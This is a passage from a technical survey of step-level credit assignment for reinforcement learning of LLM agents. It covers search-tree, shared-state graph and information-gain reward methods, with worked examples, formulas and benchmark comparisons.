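The older methods were only 2 to 3 points behind at choosing solutions, which requires an accurate total reward for each solution, but 11 to 14 points behind at finding mistakes, which requires dividing that reward correctly among the steps. Part of the larger gap may arise because the models were trained on one policy's solutions, while ProcessBench contains solutions written in other styles.

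Their method keeps the ratio but applies the outcome label to every prefix, not just to the complete solution. After $t$ tokens, the score is the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token. Training pushes this score above a positive margin at every point of a correct solution and below the corresponding negative margin at every point of an incorrect one. In the example with the two searches, the model that credits only the page would now have a higher loss on the original pair, because its score after the search is still zero. The labels are the same as those for a critic trained on final outcomes ($\lambda = 1$).

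During reinforcement learning, the step signal is the change in the running total, which is the same log-ratio as before. Only the reward model's training differs. With GRPO, average accuracy was 16.3 percent using the new reward model and 14.0 percent using the DPO-trained one. The new method also added the margin and the averaging over length. These experiments used a very small model on math problems with no outside input. In an agent's task, the prefix labels would also depend partly on luck in the environment's later replies.

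## Comparing actions from a shared state: search trees and recurring states

When an agent reaches the same state in several attempts and then acts differently, a training system can compare the actions directly. Because the state is the same, a difference in results comes from the actions or from luck afterward. Search trees create shared states by branching an attempt at chosen steps. Other methods look for states that happened to recur in ordinary attempts.

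### How a tree turns outcomes into step rewards

Each node of the tree is a situation the agent reached, and each branch is a step. The root is the start of the task, and the leaves are finished attempts. The system scores the leaves with the outcome reward and sets the value of every other node to the average of its children's values. The reward for a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

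Suppose the film agent tries two different first searches, A and B, and runs the task to the end twice from each. Both attempts after A succeed, but only one after B does. The value is 1.0 after A, 0.5 after B, and 0.75 at the root.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.75 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| Search B | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both continuations of A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
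| Successful continuation of B | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Failed continuation of B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Because each reward is a change in value, the rewards along any path add up to the outcome minus the starting value. Search B gets a negative reward even in the attempt that succeeded, because a better first search was available.

A tree takes less computation than separate reruns from every point, but as with reruns, a value based on only a few attempts is very uncertain. If both searches had a true success rate of 75 percent, their estimated values would still differ in 54 percent of trees of this size.

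The method of averaging matters when branches have different numbers of leaves. Suppose the root has two children, search A with one leaf, which succeeds, and search B with three leaves, one of which succeeds. Averaging the two children's values gives the root 0.67, while averaging all four leaves gives 0.5. The 0.5 is too low if B has more leaves only because the system chose to branch there. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaging over children is unbiased for a tree of any shape, provided the policy generates each node's children independently.

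### Trees that label data for a reward model

Some researchers build search trees before training and use the node values as labels for a reward model. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this in the simulated environments WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, the last of which has an agent carry out science experiments. This method is different from the two called *AgentPRM*.

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a quarter of the available expert demonstrations. For each of the remaining tasks, this agent built a tree by Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four stages:

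1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest value of
$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\text{parent})}{1+N(s)}}$$
and continues until it reaches a node without children. Here $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favors nodes it has rarely visited.
2. **Expansion.** The agent samples several next actions from that node, and the system merges identical ones.
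3. **Simulation.** The agent finishes the task several times from each new node. The average outcome becomes the node's first value.
4. **Backpropagation.** The system adds the new values to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

Suppose the search has visited a parent 10 times. One child has a value of 0.6 after six visits, and another has a value of 0.5 after two. With $c = 1$, their selection scores are 1.17 and 1.38, so the search explores the second child next. If a node has a value of 0.5 from four visits and gains two children with values of 1 and 0.5, backpropagation raises its value to (4 × 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.58.

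The search returns more often to promising children, so good actions get more weight in the averages than they would if the agent followed its policy. The values therefore tend to be higher than the policy's true success rates. This bias does little harm when the values are used to rank attempts, but it matters if they are used as advantages for the policy.

Xia and colleagues discarded rarely visited nodes and trained a reward model to predict the values of the rest. They compared it with an implicit reward model, trained on 16 complete attempts per task, and with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model acting as a judge. Each was used to choose the best of five attempts. The first column of results is for an agent with no special training, on nine kinds of tasks, six of which were not in the reward models' training data. The other columns are for the agent trained on demonstrations.

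| Method of choosing | Nine tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Tree-labelled reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Model judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |

The tree-labelled model was clearly the best overall, although the implicit model matched it on ALFWorld. The tree labels probably contained more information, since each averages several outcomes from a specific point. The amount of training data alone does not explain the lead, because the tree-labelled model still scored 57.6 on the nine tasks with only 4,000 labelled states. The judge was a small model, so its poor result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

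The reward model also raised the average scores of some agents other than the one that built the trees. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 62.4 to 74.9. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 52.1 to 59.3, but its score on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

These experiments tested how well the model chooses among attempts, and Xia and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. Offline trees can also supply training data for the policy. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites the work behind ReasonRAG, a method for search agents, as an example of using trees to build pairs of better and worse steps for preference training.

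An offline tree reflects the behavior of the agent that built it. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) notes that reward models trained on such trees do not adapt as the policy changes, which leaves them open to exploitation, as in Choudhury's experiments. Growing new trees throughout training avoids this problem, but the trees must then take little compute to build.

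### Tree-GRPO

Ji and colleagues designed Tree-GRPO to fit into ordinary GRPO training. For each question, the agent makes $M$ complete attempts, and each becomes the trunk of its own tree. The system then picks $N$ random steps from each tree and has the agent finish the task again from there. It can repeat this for $L$ rounds. A new branch starts halfway through an attempt on average, so it costs about half as much as a full attempt. If $B$ is the cost of a full attempt, then

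$$\text{attempts} = M(1+LN), \qquad \text{cost} \approx MB\Big(1+\frac{LN}{2}\Big).$$

With $M = 2$, $N = 2$ and $L = 1$, the system generates six attempts with the compute of four. Ji and colleagues mostly used a single round, because later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

Tree-GRPO normalizes each attempt's outcome twice, once against the attempts in the same tree and once against all attempts at the question, and adds the two results. It does not compute node values. Suppose the attempts in one tree score 1, 1 and 0, and those in a second tree score 0, 0 and 0. The two successes each get +0.71 within their tree and +1.41 overall, for a total of +2.12. The failure in the first tree gets −1.41 and −0.71, for a total of −2.12. The failures in the second tree each get 0 and −0.71, for a total of −0.71.

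All steps in an attempt still receive the same number, but a step before a branching point belongs to several attempts. If some of those attempts succeed and others fail, their contributions to that step partly cancel. For steps that every attempt in the tree shares, the within-tree advantages cancel completely, apart from differences in length. These advantages therefore mainly affect the steps after a branching point, where the attempts differ.

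Ji and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each branching point has one winning and one losing continuation. They prove that the within-tree update then points in the same direction as the update from DPO training on that pair and differs only in size.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions that require several searches. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four datasets. The budget per question is approximate and measured in full attempts. Where they tried several tree shapes, the table gives the best result.

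| Budget | GRPO | Tree-GRPO | Attempts in the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 6 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 14 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 | 24 |

Tree-GRPO with a budget of 4 did better than GRPO with a budget of 16. Its advantage was smaller with larger models: Tree-GRPO scored 37.8 percent to GRPO's 36.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 45.3 percent to 41.8 with a 14-billion-parameter model. The advantage was also small on questions that need only one search, because they offer few points at which to branch.

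Part of the improvement came from having more attempts to learn from. With a budget of 4, normalizing only over all attempts gave 33.8 percent, 2 points above GRPO, and adding the within-tree comparison gave another 3 points. Training collapsed with only the within-tree comparison, because three attempts per tree were too few for a stable average. With seven attempts per tree, that version reached 34.6 percent.

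When Ji and colleagues branched at random tokens instead of between steps, the score fell to 22.2 percent, well below ordinary GRPO. They suggest that branches in the middle of a response have no clear purpose and split the credit for a single decision.

### AT²PO and the choice of advantage

*AT²PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly chooses where to branch and assigns values to steps. For each question, the agent makes 10 complete attempts, which form one tree. In each of two rounds, the system then finds the six steps where the agent was most uncertain and has it continue again from each. This produces 22 attempts with about as much computation as 16 complete ones. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, estimated by the average negative log-probability of the tokens the agent wrote. A penalty discourages repeated branching at the same place.

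The leaves receive the usual normalized GRPO advantages, and each earlier node gets a weighted average of its children's values, with more weight on uncertain children. Each node's value serves directly as the advantage of the step that led to it.

On questions that require several searches, this method scored 48.8 percent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 46.0 percent for GRPO using similar resources. The scores were 50.2 and 48.0 percent with Qwen3-8B, and 45.8 and 44.5 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. All scores come from each method's best checkpoint.

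Most of the improvement did not come from the tree. They added the parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tree, GRPO update | 45.4 |
| Random tree, turn-level update | 47.8 |
| Branching by entropy | 48.3 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 48.8 |

The turn-level update changes how the algorithm measures and clips probability ratios, and it would also work without a tree. It added 2.3 points, while turn-level credit added only 0.5. The random tree with the GRPO update did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO, whereas Ji and colleagues found that extra attempts from a tree helped on their own.

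Zong and colleagues also tried the standard step reward, which subtracts the parent's value from the child's, and the score fell from 48.8 to 45.8 percent. This is probably because a step without siblings has the same value as its parent, so its reward is exactly zero. With 22 attempts and only 12 added branches, many steps have no siblings. Using the node's value as the advantage still gives these steps a training signal from the outcomes that followed.

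Shen and colleagues got the opposite result with CARL, which uses the difference between child and parent and leaves steps without siblings out of the update. Its average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 58.4 across seven question-answering datasets. A version with the same branching rule but outcome rewards scored 52.9, and ordinary GRPO scored 57.0. Since the outcome-reward version also scored below GRPO, much of the gap between it and CARL may reflect how badly outcome rewards worked with these trees. That version counted a shared step once for every attempt that contained it, which gave some steps far more weight than others.

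The two studies used different losses and branching rules, so comparing them doesn't show which advantage is better. Their results suggest that how steps without siblings are treated matters. When Shen and colleagues kept those steps in the update and gave them the previous step's advantage, the score was 57.5.

Software details can matter as much as the method. Zong and colleagues found that with Qwen3 models, training with Tree-GRPO's public code often collapsed early. With Qwen2.5-7B, Tree-GRPO scored 39.8 percent, below GRPO's 44.5. They traced the instability mainly to the code converting the agent's tokens to text and back. This sometimes produced different tokens, so the update trained the model on tokens it had never generated. Keeping the original tokens made training stable in their own system.

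### Where to branch

A branch is useful only if the choice made there affects the result. Shen and colleagues measured how much it does at 294 states from 70 questions. At each state, they had the agent choose its action again several times and then finish with its most likely responses, so most of the variation in outcome came from that one choice. The choice made almost no difference at more than half of the states, but at about 10 percent of them the outcome reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. Choices before a search or before opening a page mattered more than choices before reading or answering.

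Random branching, as in Tree-GRPO, therefore uses much of its budget on steps that hardly matter. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) says that a key difference among earlier tree methods for single responses is where they branch. For example, TreeRL branches at uncertain tokens and TreeRPO at reasoning steps.

For agents, entropy is the most common guide to where to branch. ARPO, published in 2025, was an early example. As Shen and colleagues describe it, ARPO builds on the observation that a model's uncertainty often rises after it receives a tool's output, and it branches at individual steps instead of sampling only whole attempts. CARL divides the number of actions already tried at a state by the state's entropy and branches where the result is lowest. Replacing this rule with random branching lowered CARL's F1 score from 58.4 to 56.2.

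Entropy is only a rough guide to where the choice of action matters, because an agent can be unsure how to phrase a query when every phrasing would work. The effect size Shen and colleagues report implies that, about 71 percent of the time, a state where the choice mattered a lot had higher entropy than one where it mattered little. The agent can also be confidently wrong, in which case entropy is low and the mistake gets no extra attempts.

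A method from July 2026 uses the correct answer to choose branching points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, call it IGRPO. At each stage, it continues from a partial attempt $h$ with probability

$$p(h) \propto \exp\big(\gamma\,\mathrm{val}(h)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{val}(h)$ is the average of two numbers, the model's current probability of the correct answer and its information gain, the rise in that probability since the previous step. The constant $\gamma$ here controls how strongly the method favors promising attempts and is not a discount. With $\gamma = 5$, an attempt with a value of 0.6 is about 7.4 times as likely to be continued as one with a value of 0.2.

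IGRPO gives all steps of an attempt the same group-relative advantage. For finished attempts, the advantage comes from the outcome, so information gain affects only which attempts the policy learns from. Attempts that stop because the system did not choose to continue them instead receive a reward based on their information gain. IGRPO's average accuracy on seven datasets was 2.9 percent higher than that of the best competing method with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1.8 percent higher with a 7-billion-parameter model.

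*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses step scores only to decide how to allocate computation. Its method, PATR, starts four attempts and pauses them at regular intervals for scoring. It splits the most promising attempts in two, continues the average ones, and stops those that score far below the median or keep repeating the same action. For FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must avoid holes, the score depends on the distance to the goal. For software repair, it comes from an existing process reward model or a model judge. Training then uses GRPO with the outcome reward.

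PATR improved results by up to 9.3 points on FrozenLake and 5.0 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The policy never receives the step scores as rewards, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in them. But the scores still influence training, because PATR keeps the stopped attempts as negative examples. If the judge stops an attempt that would have succeeded, the update discourages the steps in that attempt.

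Both methods also change what the group average measures, because making more attempts from promising positions usually raises the average above the policy's true success rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of branches grows, IGRPO's attempts follow a distribution tilted toward high information gain, and they treat it as a teacher for the policy. This works as long as information gain correlates with success, which it did on average in the attempts they examined.

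### Finding shared states after the fact

Search trees, like reruns, require a way to return to an earlier state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which avoids this requirement by using ordinary complete attempts. Eight attempts to buy the same product are likely to include some of the same web pages, and GiGPO compares the actions the agent took on each shared page.

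The method collects all steps that started from an identical state, even if they came from different attempts or different points in the same attempt. Each step's return is the final outcome, discounted by the number of steps that remained. The step advantage compares this return with the others in the group:

$$A^S(s_t,a_t) = \frac{\gamma^{\,T-t}R - \mathrm{mean}(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(s_t)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps in the group. GiGPO adds this advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

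Suppose three attempts reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens a suitable product and succeeds two steps later. In the second, it takes a detour and succeeds after five more steps. In the third, it opens the wrong product and fails. With a discount of 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.59 and 0, and the step advantages are +1.00, +0.36 and −1.36. The discount also discourages loops. If an agent visits the results page, leaves, and comes back before succeeding, its action on the first visit gets a lower return than its action on the second.

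In its original experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 90.8 percent success on ALFWorld with division by the standard deviation and 75.2 percent on WebShop without it. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) later reran GiGPO alongside GRPO and their own method, GraphGPO, in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*. The ± figures come from repeated tests and may not reflect variation between training runs.

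| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 2.1 | 83.3 ± 2.1 | 75.0 ± 2.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 ± 1.0 | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 94.3 ± 1.3 | 78.4 ± 1.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 ± 1.3 | 78.7 ± 3.9 | 95.3 ± 1.1 | 80.3 ± 1.3 |

GiGPO's large improvement over GRPO on ALFWorld has held up in other experiments. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran both with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and got 85.5 percent for GiGPO and 75.8 percent for GRPO. Cheng and colleagues found a much smaller difference on WebShop, and the two methods were practically tied on VisualSokoban in the iStar experiments.

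Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and model. GiGPO's ALFWorld result differs by more than five points between these two reruns. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports separate results for an old and a new version of the training software. Papers still often combine new runs with older published numbers. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) reruns only GraphGPO under the same settings as its own method and copies the other results from earlier papers.

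### When states do not recur

If a state appears only once, its return equals the group's mean and the step advantage is zero. GiGPO then gives that step the same credit as GRPO. This rarely matters in ALFWorld, which has a limited number of rooms, objects and actions. But two search agents seldom write the same query and receive the same passages, and two conversations seldom contain the same reply. In software repair, one different edit changes the state of the project.

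How often states recur depends on what counts as the same state. Choudhury found that full histories rarely match. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) presents a related method that compares only the latest observation, such as the text of a web page, and requires an exact match. The paper suggests that a similarity measure could replace exact matching.

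Looser matching finds more shared states, but it also treats some different states as the same. Suppose two household agents, each carrying a mug, see the same description of a kitchen counter, but only one has heated its mug. Only the other agent has reason to walk to the microwave. If GiGPO puts both steps in the same group, the difference in their returns reflects the mug's temperature as well as the choice of action.

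Even when the states truly match, GiGPO scores each action by a single continuation. If the agent makes a good choice on the results page and later selects the wrong size, the good choice gets a return of zero. Cheng and colleagues examined attempts from early ALFWorld training and found that about 22 percent of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while about 65 percent of the steps in successful attempts made none.

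### Joining attempts into a graph

GraphGPO, which Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, combines all attempts at a task into one graph. Identical states become a single node, and each step becomes an arrow from one state to the next. The method then finds the shortest known route from each state to success, even if the parts of that route come from different attempts. If $d(s')$ is the number of steps from the next state to success, the reward for a step is

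$$R^G(s,a,s') = r_{\text{succ}}\;\omega^{\,d(s')+1},$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A state with no known route to success gets a distance one greater than the longest known distance. GraphGPO normalizes the rewards of all steps leaving the same state and adds the GRPO advantage, as GiGPO does.

Suppose one agent opens the right product from the results page, picks the wrong size and fails. Another opens the wrong product first, follows a link to the right one, chooses the correct size and buys it. Because the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, GiGPO gives the first agent's click on the results page −1 and the second's +1. GraphGPO instead scores each click by how far the page it opens is from success, which is two steps for the right product's page and three for the wrong product's. With $\omega = 0.9$ and a success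 reward of 1, the two clicks get 0.73 and 0.66, which become +1 and −1 after normalization, so the failed attempt gets credit for its good first step.

Building the graph and computing the advantages required no extra attempts and took about 0.13 seconds per training iteration, compared with 217 seconds for running the agent. GraphGPO's lead over GiGPO was modest on ALFWorld and larger on WebShop with the smaller model. It was largest in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where GraphGPO solved 87.0 percent of the puzzles, compared with 76.9 percent for GiGPO and 67.1 percent for GRPO.

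When Cheng and colleagues removed the GRPO advantage, leaving only the step advantages, GiGPO's score in Sokoban fell to 62.5 percent and GraphGPO's fell to 83.1. On ALFWorld, the same change shifted results by about a point or less. Both methods improved when groups in which every attempt had the same outcome were resampled. With resampling, GiGPO reached 96.4 percent on ALFWorld and 81.3 on WebShop with the smaller model, more than GraphGPO achieved without resampling, but this required extra attempts.

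GraphGPO's graph only partly solves the problem of rare states. It makes better use of states that recur but does not make them recur more often, and a state that appears once still gets a step advantage of zero. If no attempt succeeds, there is no successful route to measure.

Relying on the shortest route also creates new errors. If nine of ten attempts from a state fail and one succeeds in two steps, the method treats the state as two steps from success. That is reasonable in a deterministic puzzle, because the agent can learn to repeat the successful moves. But when search results or a user's replies are partly random, the short route may have worked only by luck. Cheng and colleagues' proofs that the method ranks actions correctly and reduces variance both assume a deterministic environment. False matches between states are also more harmful than in GiGPO, because a single one can join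 the beginning of one attempt to the end of another and create a route to success that no agent could follow.

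## Rewarding a step for the information it gains about the answer

The correct answer to each question is usually available during training, but most of the methods so far use it only to score finished attempts. Information-gain rewards also use it to score individual steps. After each step, a model computes the probability of the correct answer, and the step earns a reward if that probability has risen. This requires no reruns, recurring states or trained reward model. However, it assumes that an agent is closer to success whenever a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability.

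### How IGPO computes the reward

Wang and colleagues call their version IGPO. After the agent completes an attempt, the training system takes the transcript up to the end of each turn and appends a stock thought, "Now there's enough information to answer", followed by the gold answer (the known correct one). The policy then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer, using appended text that the agent never saw during the attempt.

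If $h_t$ is the transcript up to the end of turn $t$ and the gold answer has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the score is the mean log-probability

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(y_j \mid h_t, y_{<j}),$$

and the reward for the turn is the change

$$r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}.$$

The starting score $\ell_0$ comes from the question alone. The last turn, in which the agent writes its own answer, gets the outcome reward instead.

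Suppose the gold answer in the film example has a mean log-probability of −2.0 before any search, and −1.2, −1.3 and −0.4 after the three searches. The last column converts each score to a probability before taking the difference.

| Step | Score before | Score after | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.17 |
| Second search | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
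| Third search | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.40 |

The first and third searches gain almost the same amount in log-probability, but the third gains more than twice as much in probability. The choice of scale can also change which search looks best. If the final score were −0.6, the third search would gain less than the first in log-probability (0.7 versus 0.8) but more in probability (0.28 versus 0.17).

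Like implicit rewards, gains in log-probability favor early progress toward an unlikely answer. They also magnify small changes in very low probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried both probabilities and log-probabilities. The average score with log-probabilities was 0.8 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter one. They did not report the variation between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

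IGPO normalizes the rewards, then gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Without the normalization and the outcome reward, the three searches would get +1.6, +0.8 and +0.9. The second search made the gold answer slightly less likely, but it would still get +0.8 because a good search followed it.

IGPO scores all the turns in a single pass through the model. Scoring them separately would require one pass per turn, each rereading most of the same transcript. IGPO appends one copy of the gold answer for each turn to the end of the finished transcript. It then changes the attention mask, which controls what text each token can draw on, so that each copy can draw only on the transcript up to its own turn. Because answers are short compared with transcripts, this scoring slowed each training step by less than 0.02 percent.

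### Results with IGPO

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with Google search in at most ten turns. They tested the models on seven datasets, three with questions that usually need one search and four with questions that need several. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
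|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Information gain alone did slightly better overall than the outcome reward, even though it gives the agent no direct reward for writing a correct answer. With both models, it did worse on the three single-search datasets and better on the other four. For example, the larger model's score rose from 57.7 to 63.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, but fell from 40.3 to 37.3 on Natural Questions, which usually requires only one page.

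Combining the rewards improved on GRPO by 16.6 points with the smaller model and 8.3 with the larger one. The smaller model had more groups with zero advantage, and information gains can still differ between steps in those groups.

The paper's comparison with other published agents is weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues copied many of those scores from earlier papers. They list seven scores for GiGPO as F1 scores. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, list the same seven numbers as exact-match rates, so at least one paper mislabels them. An exact-match rate gives no credit for partly correct answers, so it can't be higher than the F1 score for the same answers. If the numbers are exact-match rates, IGPO's lead over GiGPO looks larger than it is.

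A later rerun found a much smaller benefit. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, trained agents to answer questions about images using web search. With a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 46.0 percent for IGPO and 45.0 percent for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 53.0 percent for IGPO and 51.9 percent for GRPO. These agents had learned from 10,000 example trajectories before reinforcement learning, so they probably failed less often at the start, which would leave less for information gain to fix. The different tasks and models could also explain the smaller benefit.

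### Comparing real search results with random ones

IGPO's reward for a turn combines the effects of the agent's reasoning, its query and the search results. Liang and colleagues try to isolate the effect of the results. IG-Search keeps the transcript up to the query but replaces the documents it returned, and the agent's summary of them, with ones from an unrelated question. If $C_t$ is the real transcript and $C_t^{(j)}$ is a version with random documents, the reward is

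$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \ell(C_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(C_t^{(j)}),$$

where $\ell$ is again the policy's mean log-probability of the gold answer. The experiments used $N = 3$ random versions.

In one training example, the agent had to name the father of "the father of modern experimental psychology". It searched for that phrase and found a page about Wilhelm Wundt that also named his parents. The gold answer, Maximilian Wundt, scored −1.82 with the real documents and an average of −3.54 with random ones, so the search received a reward of +1.72.

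The reward goes only to the tokens of the query, because the query determines what the search engine returns. If the query has $n_t$ tokens, each one gets the advantage

$$\hat A + \alpha\,\frac{\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_t}{n_t},$$

where $\hat A$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and $\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_t$ is the gain after three adjustments. The system sets gains smaller than 0.5 to zero, multiplies negative gains by 0.1, and compresses gains larger than 3.

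Gains near zero can be misleading when the policy already knows the answer. One agent, asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, searched for "Eiffel Tower completion year" and found a correct page. The gold answer, 1889, scored lower with that page (−0.42) than with random documents (−0.18), probably because the page also mentioned 1887. Without the first adjustment, the reward would have penalized the agent for a good query.

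Liang and colleagues tested these choices with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same seven datasets as IGPO, but with an offline copy of Wikipedia instead of Google.

| Version | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 |
| No compression of large gains | 42.0 |
| Small gains kept | 41.6 |
| No division by query length | 40.8 |
| Empty results instead of random ones | 40.3 |
| No information-gain reward | 40.3 |
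| Negative gains at full strength | 39.1 |

With full penalties, the agent did worse than with no information-gain reward, because it learned to avoid searching. Without the division by query length, it learned to write needlessly long queries, because the bonus was added again for every extra token. Comparing the real results with an empty space removed the entire benefit. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between the two transcripts, which can change the score regardless of what the documents contain.

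IG-Search also outperformed the same system without information gain in repeated training runs, averaging 43.0 percent compared with 40.5. GiGPO averaged 42.1 percent, but that figure depends heavily on its score of 64.1 on one dataset of 125 questions. IG-Search did better on the other six datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, IG-Search averaged 47.9 percent and GiGPO averaged 47.2.

The reward also helped when every attempt at a question failed, which happened on about 58 percent of the questions in a batch at the start of training. In one such group, two agents had to name the director of the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture for 1994. One searched for that year's winner and found a page naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, but answered with the producer's name. The other searched for "best picture movies" and learned almost nothing. GRPO gave both agents zero,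 but the first agent's opening search had an information gain of 1.58, compared with 0.08 for the second's.

Scoring the random versions made each training step about 6.4 percent slower. The trained agent made fewer unnecessary searches. On questions that needed only one search, it averaged 1.3, while the system without information gain averaged 2.0. On harder questions, the averages were nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.3.

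### Using a fixed model as the scorer

In IGPO and IG-Search, the policy's own probabilities determine the rewards, so the same search can earn a different reward after each update. If the policy memorizes the answer to a training question, even an excellent search will earn almost nothing. Using a separate, fixed model to compute the rewards avoids both problems.

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a teacher model to score the gold answer. Each segment of reasoning and tool use earns the rise in the teacher's log-likelihood of that answer, which they treat as the potential in potential-based shaping:

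$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}), \qquad \Phi(h) = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{gold answer} \mid h).$$

A fixed teacher meets the assumption, in the theorem of Ng and colleagues, that the potential of a state does not change. The theorem's guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of every attempt. IGPO does not meet this condition, so an agent that finds the evidence and then answers incorrectly keeps its total gain.

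With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Xie and colleagues improved on PPO's average scores across seven question-answering datasets by 11.8 percent for exact match and 13.6 percent for F1. They also found training more stable.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the policy from before training. They also change the scale again. Moving the mean log-probability from −5.1 to −5.0 hardly brings the answer closer, while moving it from −0.2 to −0.1 removes half of the remaining gap. TRACE therefore rewards the relative reduction in the gap:

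$$\delta_t = \log\frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}, \qquad d_t = -\ell_t + \epsilon.$$

The constant $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 in training, prevents huge rewards when the gap is almost zero. These rewards still telescope, so useless extra steps cannot increase the total.

A search may return only a list of links, and the answer may become likely only when the agent opens one of them. To give the search some credit, TRACE averages each step's reward with those of the next two steps:

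$$c_t = \frac{\delta_t + 0.8\,\delta_{t+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{t+2}}{1 + 0.8 + 0.64}.$$

Near the end of an attempt, the average includes only the steps that remain. Applied to the scores from the film example, the formulas give the following rewards:

| Step | IGPO gain | TRACE, one step | TRACE, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | +0.8 | +0.48 | +0.44 |
| Second search | −0.1 | −0.07 | +0.42 |
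| Third search | +0.9 | +1.03 | +1.03 |

The averaging gives the useless second search almost as much credit as the first, only because the third search came right after it. It also stops the rewards from telescoping exactly. TRACE adds a share of the outcome advantage to the last few searches, then combines the result with the usual GRPO advantage, giving the step reward a weight of 0.2.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 agents on synthetic questions that required evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of difficult web research.

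| Method | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, possibly because search agents seldom reach identical states. TRACE beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models. This makes a chance result less likely, although each model's four scores come from the same trained agent.

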